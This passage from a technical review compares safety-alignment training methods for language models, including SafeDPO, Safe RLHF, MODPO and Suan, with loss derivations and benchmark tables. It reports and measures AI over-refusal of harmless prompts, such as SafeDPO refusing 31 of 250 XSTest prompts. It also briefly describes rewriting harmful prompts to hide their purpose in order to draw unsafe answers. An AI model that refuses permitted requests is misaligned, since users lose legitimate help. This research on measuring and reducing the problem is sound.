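Kim and colleagues assume that for every prompt, the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least some fixed $\delta$. They consider this mild, since a refusal is always possible. They also assume that rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum. An infinite penalty is then unnecessary, and a finite penalty $C$ keeps the probability of an unsafe response below $\epsilon$ if

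$$C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

For example, if rewards span 10 points, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model responds safely only 1 per cent of the time, a penalty of about 11.2 is enough to hold unsafe responses below 0.1 per cent. Most of the penalty offsets the span of the rewards, so that no amount of helpfulness can make up for being unsafe.

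*BSO* derives the same relabelling from a finite penalty. Subtracting $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response reverses a preference for an unsafe response over a safe one once $C$ exceeds the difference in helpfulness. But putting a very large $C$ into the loss makes training unstable, because the loss contains an exponential of $C$. Swapping and dropping pairs has much the same effect without needing a large $C$.

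The equivalence is weaker in practice because it requires correct safety labels and pairs that cover the responses the model might write. The three-response example from Xu and colleagues also applies to SafeDPO, since the loss does not stop probability from moving to an unsafe response that appears in no pair.

Dropping pairs can also remove a harmful prompt from training altogether, a drawback the theory leaves out. This could affect many prompts, since both responses are unsafe in 44 per cent of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs used in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*. It would be better to generate a safe response to such a prompt and pair it with one of the unsafe ones.

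### The safety margin

SafeDPO has one setting that DPO lacks, which Kim and colleagues call a safety margin. "Margin" already means the difference between the two implicit rewards here, so "offset" is a clearer name. When the preferred response is safe and the rejected one unsafe, the method subtracts an offset $\Delta$ from the margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \text{update weight} = \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

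In the earlier DPO example, the margin reached 1.7 and the pair's weight fell to about 0.15. With an offset of 5, the weight at the same margin is 0.96, so the pair still has almost its full effect on the model.

| Offset | Weight at a margin of 1.7 | Margin at which the weight falls to 0.5 | Growth in the log-probability gap this takes when $\beta$ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
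| 5 | 0.96 | 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 1.0000 | 50 | 500 |

Kim and colleagues prove that the offset doesn't change the best model. The best model gives unsafe responses a probability of zero, so its margin on a safe–unsafe pair is infinite, and subtracting 5 or 50 leaves it infinite. Pairs of two safe responses have no offset.

Training stops long before any margin becomes infinite, so the offset does affect the final model. At an offset of 50, every safe–unsafe pair keeps its full weight until the end of training, no matter how well the model separates the two responses. This is close to unweighted DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. Kim and colleagues saw helpfulness fall at 50 and recommend values up to 10. They used 10 in their main comparisons, which keeps the weight near its maximum until the log-probability gap has grown by several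 dozen.

### How SafeDPO performed

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-family model on about 27,000 entries from PKU-SafeRLHF, then trained it with several methods. They also compared the results with released models trained with SACPO, which handles helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The first two columns of the table show scores from a cost model and a reward model from the Peking University group. On the helpfulness scale, the fine-tuned model is at 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness preferences is at 10. GPT-5.1 judged the responses to XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones.

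| Training | Harmless ratio on PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio on XSTest | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 45.5% | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 37.6% | 10 | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 49.8% | 9.1 | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness preferences | 75.7% | 0.5 | 81.5% | 4% |
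| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 4.2 | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 2.8 | 86% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 4.6 | 100% | 12.4% |

The third row is the most useful comparison because its data differ from SafeDPO's only in lacking the swapped pairs. In a separate run, Kim and colleagues gave this filtered version the same offset of 10. Its harmless ratio was 62.1 per cent, against 97.2 per cent for SafeDPO, and its helpfulness was 8.8, against 4.9. The swapped pairs, in which the safe response had lost on helpfulness, therefore account for about 35 points of the harmless ratio and for the drop in helpfulness. This is good evidence that pairs like A–B determine the balance between safety and helpfulness.

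The offset itself may matter more than Kim and colleagues suggest. They describe its effect on the other kinds of DPO as modest, but it raised the harmless ratio of DPO on harmlessness preferences from 76.8 to 93.9 per cent and also improved helpfulness. These results are not far behind SafeDPO's, although SafeDPO doesn't need harmlessness preferences.

On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no unsafe responses to the 200 harmful prompts, though its true failure rate could still be about 1.5 per cent. It fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, while SACPO refused 6. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the hard ban, which makes the model cautious whenever a harmless prompt looks like a harmful one. The relabelling also swaps pairs only in favour of the safe response, so a developer who uses SafeDPO should add harmless prompts that look harmful, with an answer preferred to a refusal.

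Cherednichenko and Klypa also found more over-refusal with SafeDPO. In their Gemma 2 run, the likelihood of preferred responses fell markedly under both SafeDPO and DPO, so relabelling the pairs doesn't prevent likelihood displacement.

SafeDPO's main practical advantage is its training speed. Training took 1,388 seconds, compared with about 35,200 for Safe RLHF, including the time to train its reward and cost models. With the same settings, SafeDPO's harmless ratio was between 95.5 and 97.9 per cent for models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

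### Two meanings of "helpful"

Kim and colleagues also had five people rate two responses per model to each of 100 test questions. The raters judged 94.3 per cent of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9 per cent helpful, compared with 93.2 and 49.7 per cent for Safe RLHF, and 43 and 86.8 per cent for the fine-tuned model. They found the fine-tuned model by far the most helpful, but GPT-4 gave it the lowest helpfulness score of all the models, 4.25 out of 10, and gave SafeDPO the highest, 8.14.

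The human and GPT-4 evaluations defined helpfulness differently. For a test question about how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing, human raters were instructed to mark tips for hiding the abuse as helpful but harmful, and advice on managing frustration as harmless but not helpful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, responses that redirect the user like this often count as both safe and helpful. GPT-4's scores are closer to the dataset's definition. When a user asked for the best scams, GPT-4 scored a detailed list of scams 1 or 2 for helpfulness, depending on the evaluation prompt, and scored SafeDPO's suggestion of legal ways to earn money 8 to 10.

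Kim and colleagues separated helpfulness from safety by having GPT-5.1 compare responses only where both models had been safe. It rated SafeDPO more helpful than Safe RLHF in 60 per cent of these comparisons, and more helpful than DPO trained on helpfulness preferences in 62 per cent. This supports their claim that SafeDPO's advantage isn't only in safety, though the evidence comes from one judge model. Scores can also favour a method trained against a similar scorer. Safe RLHF scored 10 and SafeDPO 1.3 on an older reward model almost identical to the one used to train Safe RLHF.

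The definition of helpfulness also determines how many pairs are in conflict. In the example, C scores 7 because a safe alternative counts as help. Under the human raters' instructions, C would score about as low as A. If a judge gave B only 1 for helpfulness because its content is dangerous, B would lose to A on both goals and there would be no conflict. Developers should choose a definition before they collect labels, because if a judge counts safety as part of helpfulness, any weighted score will count safety twice.

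### Self-Priority Alignment: safety first, with the model as its own judge

SafeDPO needs someone to supply safety labels. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, describe Self-Priority Alignment, in which the model in training produces and scores all of its own data:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt and scores each one from 1 to 10 for safety and for helpfulness.
2. It reads all the responses with their scores and writes a refined response, which it also scores.
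3. A consistency filter keeps the prompt only if the refined response scores strictly higher than every sampled one on both goals.
4. A variance filter removes prompts whose scores vary too widely, and those whose scores don't vary enough to be informative.
5. The remaining responses form pairs ranked by safety first and helpfulness second. The differences in the two scores must add up to at least a minimum gap.
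6. The model trains on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length.

The variance filter is based on a comparison of Mistral-7B's scores with those of the much stronger GPT-4o on 400 prompts. Huang, Wang and Zhang added the prompts in order of how much their scores varied, and agreement between the two models fell sharply after they had added about a third. A weak judge is evidently less reliable when the responses differ a lot.

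The consistency filter keeps a prompt only if the refined response scores higher than every sampled response on both safety and helpfulness. If C were the refined response in the example, the prompt would fail, because C only equals A on safety and scores below B on helpfulness. A prompt also fails if any sampled response already has a 10 on either goal. Every labelling rule therefore gives the same label to a pair that includes the refined response. The two goals can conflict only in pairs of sampled responses.

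A pair with such a conflict can easily pass the minimum gap but still get a small training weight. *SPA* (2025), a longer version of the same work, lists trial values of 2, 3 and 4 for the gap. The differences between A and B total 11 (5 + 6), so the pair passes. But each pair's weight in the loss depends on the difference between its summed scores, which are 12 for A, 13 for B and 16 for C. With the simplest setting and only these three pairs in the batch, the weights are 0.38 for A–B, 1.13 for B–C and 1.5 for A–C. A–B is still labelled by safety first, but it has little influence because its gain in safety and its loss in helpfulness nearly cancel.

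The weights can also emphasize pairs with unreliable labels. Suppose one response scores 9 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, and another scores 8 and 9. A safety-first rule prefers the less helpful response because of a single point, which could easily be noise in the model's scoring. The summed scores differ by 5, so this pair gets more weight than any in the example. If both responses are safe, the model learns to be less helpful without becoming safer. Treating safety scores above a threshold as equal would avoid this, and so would requiring a separate minimum gap between safety scores.

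### Results of Self-Priority Alignment

Huang, Wang and Zhang trained two chat models on prompts from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuard. They started from only 300 prompts in each case and tested on 500. GPT-4o scored the responses out of 10.

| Model and dataset | Safety before | Safety after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.62 | 9.90 | 5.23 | 7.14 |
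| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 8.22 | 8.85 | 6.09 | 6.22 |
| Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 8.83 | 9.76 | 7.53 | 8.39 |
| Mistral-7B, WildGuard | 6.83 | 7.27 | 7.15 | 7.44 |

GPT-4o's scores for safety and helpfulness both rose in all four cases. Both also improved in each case with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of four human raters on 81 to 94 per cent of the safety and helpfulness comparisons on these datasets. General knowledge scores changed by less than 2 points. The same procedure with honesty in place of safety raised Llama's honesty score from 6.30 to 7.75 and left its helpfulness about the same.

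The results transferred less well. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama's safety score on WildGuard rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but its helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. As the number of training prompts increased, safety improved slightly, while helpfulness dropped and then only partly recovered. Huang, Wang and Zhang don't report refusal rates on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so some of the safety gain may come from over-refusal.

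Safety-first ordering probably didn't produce the gains. The comparison methods included pairs ranked by a weighted score, with weights from 6:4 to 9:1 in favour of safety. At 9:1, one point of safety is worth nine points of helpfulness, which is the largest difference the scale allows. With whole-number scores, this gives the same order as safety first except for an occasional tie. Yet the 9:1 model scored 6.17 for helpfulness and the full method scored 7.14, while both scored 9.90 for safety. The ordering can't explain a gap of almost a point in helpfulness. The filters can't explain much of it either, since removing them lowered Llama's helpfulness only from 7.14 to 6.99. The refined responses are the most likely cause, because they give the model an example like C to learn from. The weighted version used only sampled responses, so it may often have lacked such an example.

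*SPA* proves that a large enough weight on safety always reproduces safety-first ordering, and the 9:1 weighting is one case of this. But the proof uses a squared-error loss, while the experiments use a weighted SimPO loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained model puts safety first.

### A weighted score in practice

Many developers prefer a weighted score because they can adjust it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, use one to label 53,101 prompts that combine text with an image. Nine models each respond to every prompt, and two reward models score the responses for harmlessness and helpfulness. After putting both scores on a common scale, Wu and colleagues compute

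$$S = \lambda \times \text{harmlessness} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{helpfulness}$$

The response with the highest $S$ is the preferred one, and one of the other eight, chosen at random, is the rejected one. The weight $\lambda$ was selected on held-out data and set to 0.8 for two models and 0.9 for the third. With the raw scores in the example, a weight of 0.8 gives 8.6 for C, 7.8 for A and 5.0 for B, the same order as safety first.

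Every pair includes the best response, so A–B would never enter the training data. C would be preferred to either A or B, depending on which is drawn. This avoids teaching the model that a bare refusal is a good response, as long as at least one of the nine responses is both safe and helpful. However, a randomly drawn rejected response can be nearly as good as the preferred one, which leaves little contrast in the pair.

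For Qwen2-VL-7B, the average share of safe responses on eight benchmarks rose from 71.5 to 96.9 per cent after SFT and preference training, with an over-refusal rate of 6.3 per cent. These figures are weak evidence about the weighted score itself, because Wu and colleagues also trained on 10,115 pairs of prompts with the same text but different images, one safe and one unsafe, and removing these pairs made the trade-off worse.

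### How much a single overall vote reveals about safety

All of these rules need a separate judgment of safety, but many preference datasets have only one overall vote per pair. A study of medical answers suggests what that vote leaves out. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians choose between answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote each one. The clinicians also rated each answer on several criteria from −2 to +2. The table covers the roughly 5,200 comparisons with complete ratings, except that about a quarter lack ratings for the last two criteria.

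| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Both rated equal | Chosen answer rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Between 39 and 46 per cent of votes, depending on the criterion, went to an answer that the clinician had rated no better than the other. In 19.8 per cent of comparisons, the chosen answer was rated no better on any of these criteria. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

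The figures support a narrower conclusion. The votes rarely contradicted the safety ratings, but a vote alone isn't enough to tell whether safety influenced it. Nearly all of the uninformative votes are ties. When a clinician did rate one answer as less harmful, the vote went to that answer about 93 per cent of the time. The true agreement may be lower, because the same person gave both judgments and may have wanted them to match.

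Other qualities presumably decided many of the ties. Preferred answers were longer, and a statistical model that used only length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than one that used accuracy and harmlessness. The two sets of qualities overlap heavily, so this doesn't prove that clinicians cared more about presentation. Refusals and advice to seek urgent care had almost no effect on the votes, though both were rare.

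A tie on safety can be harmless or damaging for training. If both answers are safe, the model learns from the vote to write better answers, which is how SafeDPO uses such pairs, but if both are unsafe, it learns to prefer the clearer or longer unsafe answer. A single vote doesn't distinguish the two cases, and DPO gives both pairs the same starting weight. More votes of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them either, but a safety label on each response would.

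Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing the vote whenever the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. They used this rule to re-rank the 13 models, not to train one. As a labelling rule, it resembles safety first, but it would change at most about 6 per cent of the votes and leave ties unchanged. A developer would also have to drop or repair pairs where both answers are unsafe.

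Safety and helpfulness probably conflict much more often in data built from harmful requests than in data built from ordinary ones. A doctor's question usually has an answer that is both safe and helpful, but the most helpful response to a request for poisons is the dangerous one. A single overall preference is therefore a reasonable choice for ordinary prompts, where both responses are likely to be safe, but a poor choice for harmful prompts and prompts that resemble them.

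With separate labels, one wrong safety label can reverse a pair. If an annotator marks a correct answer about killing a Python process as unsafe, SafeDPO swaps it with the refusal and trains on the mistake at nearly full weight. If people can check only some of the pairs, the ones to check first are those in which the more helpful response is labelled unsafe.

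## Training objectives that handle two goals

SafeDPO settles conflicts between safety and helpfulness before training, by swapping the responses in a pair or dropping the pair. Other methods keep both the safety and helpfulness judgments and combine them in the training objective. Most start with the goal of making the model as helpful as possible while keeping harm under a limit.

### Safe RLHF: helpfulness under a limit on harm

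Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, first wrote this down for language models. They wanted the highest average reward $R$ from a model whose every response has a cost $C$ of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible response, so they put the limit on the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

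The constant $d$ makes the limit stricter. With $d = 0$, a model that gives these two responses passes:

| Response | Cost |
|---|---|
| An explanation of how hurricanes form | −6 |
| A list of poisons and their suppliers | +4 |

The average is −1, so the very safe response offsets the dangerous one. Setting $d$ to 2 would catch this case, but not if the hurricane explanation scored −10. If each response were labeled safe or unsafe instead of given a score, a limit on the average would limit the share of unsafe responses, and a safe response would get no extra credit for being very safe.

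The cost model has to learn both which of two responses is worse and where zero lies. Its loss therefore has one term for the pair and one for each safety label:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful response, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The label terms work like comparisons with an imaginary response whose cost is zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe. An unsafe response adds 1.31 to the loss if its cost is −1, and 0.31 if its cost is +1. When Dai and colleagues replaced this cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less.

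To enforce the limit, they subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for prompts with images, gives the update rule:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

$J_C$ is a moving average of the cost, minus the limit. If $\lambda$ is 1, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, $\lambda$ rises to 1.22. If the average cost is 2 below the limit, $\lambda$ falls to 0.82. Ji and colleagues also divide the combined loss by $1+\lambda$, so a large multiplier changes the balance between the two goals without making the updates much larger. At $\lambda = 9$, helpfulness has a tenth of the total weight.

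Dai and colleagues applied the full Safe RLHF procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and collected new red-teaming prompts before the second and third rounds. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means it would beat the original about 89 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness. They didn't report over-refusal, which Kim and colleagues found to be fairly low when they later tested Safe RLHF.

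They also tried fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the moving multiplier. This is a little surprising because, in theory, an unconstrained problem with the right fixed weight has the same solution as the constrained problem. The moving multiplier has the advantage that nobody needs to know that weight in advance, but testing seven fixed weights is not enough to show that it has any other advantage.

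Later methods replace the constraint on average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires the model to be safe with high statistical confidence, while RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both still change the model's parameters by modifying the training objective.

### MODPO: the second goal as a shift in the margin

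For any fixed multiplier, the best model is the reference model reweighted by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, just as in the derivation of DPO. Solving for the helpfulness reward and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that needs no reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \lambda\,[\,c(y_w) - c(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin, and the preferred response $y_w$ is the more helpful one. The helpfulness judgments come from the pairs, and a separate scorer assigns the costs.

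MODPO (multi-objective DPO), the method in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, has this form. It gives the goals weights, $w_0$ for helpfulness and $w_1$ for safety, and uses a safety score $r_1$ in place of a cost:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{m}{w_0} - \frac{w_1}{w_0}\big[r_1(y_w) - r_1(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The method needs preference pairs for helpfulness and an already trained safety scorer. Its main result is that it matches RLHF with several weighted rewards in theory and takes less computation in practice. The experiments covered at most three goals and no multi-turn conversations.

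The shift changes how much each pair affects the model's update. If $\lambda$ times the cost gap is 5, a pair's update weight at the start of training is 0.007 when the preferred response is the more harmful of the two and 0.993 when it is the less harmful.

However, the shift never changes which answer a vote pushes the model towards. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators prefer a harmful answer to a refusal. Their votes have a combined weight of about 0.6, while the 10 opposing votes have 9.9, so the model moves towards the refusal, as the theory predicts. But most datasets have only one vote per pair. If that vote favours the harmful answer, there is no opposing vote, and the pair still pushes the model very weakly towards harm. The model then has to learn to refuse from other pairs. This is a good practical reason to swap such pairs, as SafeDPO does.

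Two related methods let the multiplier change during training, as in Safe RLHF. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) alternates between training on pairs relabelled with the current multiplier and updating the multiplier from the model's measured cost. The relabelling can reverse which response in a pair is preferred, but it needs both a reward model and a cost model. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) keeps the original labels and uses a single multiplier to shift the margin by the difference in cost between the two responses. Its implementation achieves the same effect by tilting the reference model against high-cost responses, leaving the DPO loss unchanged.

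### Self-MOA: MODPO on small models

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) used MODPO to train four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters without human labels. They first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions and answers. Their method, Self-MOA, then rewrites harmful prompts to hide their purpose, looks for versions that draw unsafe answers, and scores several responses to each prompt with automatic judges. It trains the model again after about every 1,000 new preference pairs.

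On prompts meant to draw harmful answers, Self-MOA was 17.1 per cent safer by an automatic score and 6.75 per cent less helpful than MODPO trained on about 70,000 pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF data. Self-MOA used between an eleventh and a sixth as much data. Human ratings of Self-MOA are less favourable.

| Human safety rating (higher is better) | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
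| After removing safety training | 2.10 | 2.97 | 2.43 | 2.77 |
| MODPO on PKU-SafeRLHF | 2.13 | 3.67 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Self-MOA | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.83 | 3.67 |

Self-MOA's average is 7.94 per cent higher, but the difference comes entirely from Gemma 2, where MODPO on the fixed data barely worked. Across the other three models, the two averages are 3.60 and 3.61. Each model answered only 30 prompts for this test, and one person rated each response.

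Saha and colleagues also changed the loss in a way that matters more than they suggest. They set the weights to 0.99 for safety and 0.01 for helpfulness, then dropped the division by the helpfulness weight, $w_0$, because it caused very large updates. Dividing by 0.01 does multiply everything inside the sigmoid by 100, but it also gives the helpfulness votes their low weight. Without the division, safety has a hundredth of its previous relative weight, so "0.99 to 0.01" no longer describes the balance. A smaller learning rate would have been a safer way to limit the updates.

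### SACPO and BFPO: one goal after the other, or one ranking

SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), splits the problem in two. The factor $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ is the product of a helpfulness factor and a safety factor, so a developer can apply them in turn. An ordinary DPO run on helpfulness pairs gives a model $\pi_r$. A further run on safety pairs uses $\pi_r$ as its reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$:

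$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_u \mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $y_s$ is the safer response and $y_u$ the less safe one. SACPO needs no reward or cost model, and the helpfulness and safety pairs can come from different datasets. The safety stage can also use another loss, such as KTO, which learns from single responses. In tests by Kim and colleagues, SACPO was about as safe as Safe RLHF but somewhat less helpful.

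A strong emphasis on safety can degrade the model's text. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 10, the safety run uses an effective $\beta$ of 0.01, the setting at which ordinary DPO ruined the text of a Llama 3.1 model. In theory, the two stages can go in either order, because multiplication doesn't depend on order. But real training runs stop early and use limited data, so the later stage can partly undo the earlier one, and order did matter in the MORA experiments.

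BFPO, presented at ICLR 2025, trains a model on a single ranking that combines helpfulness and safety. Much of the balancing between the two then happens during labelling, and the ranking stays fixed even if the model turns out too harmful or too cautious halfway through training.

### Suan: stop early and stay close

Cherednichenko and Klypa took a different approach with Suan. Training rarely runs until it reaches the theoretical optimum, so they argue that the gradient matters more than the solution it would eventually reach. They therefore designed the gradient directly and worked back to the loss, which has two terms:

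$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + \tau\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log\cosh\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)$$

The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_P + \beta\mathcal{L}_R$. Here $\beta$ is just the weight on the reference term, unlike in DPO. The recommended values are $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

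Let $g$ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The preference term $\mathcal{L}_P$ then has this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_P = -\sigma(-g - \tau)\,\nabla_\theta\, g$$

The direction of the update, $\nabla_\theta\, g$, is the same as in DPO, but its weight depends on which response the current model finds more likely, regardless of the reference model. In the worked example for DPO, where the reference model favoured the unsafe response by 10, the pair started with a weight of 0.5. With Suan, it starts at 0.9999. Once the safe response leads by 7, the weight is 0.0003 with Suan and still 0.15 with DPO. The constant $\tau$ lowers Suan's weight further, to 0.27 when the two responses are equally likely, whereas SafeDPO's offset raises the weight.

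The reference term $\mathcal{L}_R$ has this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \Big(\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If a response has become less likely than under the reference model, the number in brackets is negative and the update raises the response's probability, while if it has become more likely, the update lowers its probability. The number always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so this term can't outweigh the preference term, whereas an ordinary squared penalty could.

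Unlike DPO's margin, the reference term acts on each response separately. The two hypothetical runs from the DPO example show the difference. The safe response gained probability in run A, while both responses lost a lot of it in run B.

| | Safe minus unsafe | DPO loss | Suan's preference term | Suan's reference term × 0.1 | Suan's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −10 | 0.693 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
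| Run A | 7 | 0.168 | 0.0003 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Run B | 7 | 0.168 | 0.0003 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

DPO scores the two runs equally. Suan clearly favours run A, but it would favour stopping well short of either run. If the two log-probabilities could move freely, its terms would balance when the safe response was about seven times as likely as the unsafe one.

Suan's loss contains no safety labels or helpfulness score. Cherednichenko and Klypa used the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF to pair safe responses with unsafe ones, so the model learns safety from the pairs. Its helpfulness comes from the earlier fine-tuning, which the reference term is meant to preserve. To make the model more helpful as well, a developer would need to add pairs that teach helpfulness.

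The preference term as written handles length poorly, because a log-probability is a sum over tokens and long responses have much lower values than short ones. If a short refusal has a log-probability of −30 and a long harmful answer has −150, Suan gives the pair a weight of practically zero, as if the model had already learned it. But the model may still comply with the request nearly every time, because there are a great many possible harmful answers, each of them improbable. DPO would give the pair a starting weight of 0.5. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length, as SimPO does, might help.

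### How Suan compares with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO

The comparison covers eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, one each from the Mistral, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 3, Yi 1.5, DeepSeek and OLMo 3 families. It also includes IPO (identity preference optimisation), which uses a squared loss to push the gap between the two log-probabilities towards a fixed target. The table averages results over the eight models, and over four sets of harmful prompts and three sets of ordinary ones.

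| Training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal on OR-Bench | Answer quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 |

Suan refuses about as few harmless prompts as IPO and resists attacks far better. Compared with DPO, it cuts over-refusal on OR-Bench from 31.7 to 4.0 per cent, but nearly twice as many attacks succeed. That is a good trade-off for many uses, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim of superior safety. The pattern also holds for individual models. Llama 3.1 refused 29.9 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts when trained with DPO and 3.6 per cent when trained with Suan, while attack success on SORRY-Bench was 2.8 and 9.1 per cent respectively. When asked how to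 create a harmless virtual virus for teaching, the Mistral models trained with DPO and SafeDPO declined, while the one trained with Suan listed the steps.

Suan also preserved more general knowledge than DPO or SafeDPO. Average accuracy on MMLU was 59.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 57.7 with Suan, 54.6 with DPO and 49.9 with SafeDPO. But on ARC, a science test, the Mistral model's score fell from 78.7 to 66.8 per cent with Suan, a bigger loss than with DPO.

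Cherednichenko and Klypa credit the reference term with preventing likelihood displacement. In their Gemma 2 run, the likelihood of the preferred responses stayed much closer to its starting level under Suan than under DPO or SafeDPO. This supports their claim, but it is weaker evidence that displacement causes over-refusal, because Gemma 2 had the lowest over-refusal of the eight DPO models on both benchmarks (13.6 and 11.1 per cent). IPO also has little over-refusal, even though its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. IPO and Suan both stop pushing the two log-probabilities apart once a pair is ranked well enough, and that may matter more than the reference term. Training with $\mathcal{L}_P$ alone would settle which matters more.

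The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage. They ran with the default settings from their original papers, while Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings based on its scores on AlpacaEval, Malicious Instruct and XSTest, three of the benchmarks in the final comparison. All methods used the same learning rate, but a rate that suits Suan could be too high for SafeDPO, because SafeDPO's offset keeps its updates near full strength for a long time. SafeDPO's answer quality of 2.70 is much worse than Kim and colleagues' results would suggest.

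The choice of $\tau$ looks unimportant. On Llama 3.1, values from 0.5 to 3 gave AlpacaEval scores between 4.51 and 4.60. That range is smaller than the gap between two measurements of the recommended settings, which scored 4.60 in the test of $\tau$ and 4.46 in the main results.

### B-DPO, BSO and Cat-DPO

B-DPO changes how strongly each side of a pair affects the model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how much a prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each response, a quantity called mutual information. The response with the higher value $I$ gets the lower weight:

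$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\lambda_w \hat r_w - \lambda_l \hat r_l\big), \qquad \lambda_w = \frac{2I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}$$

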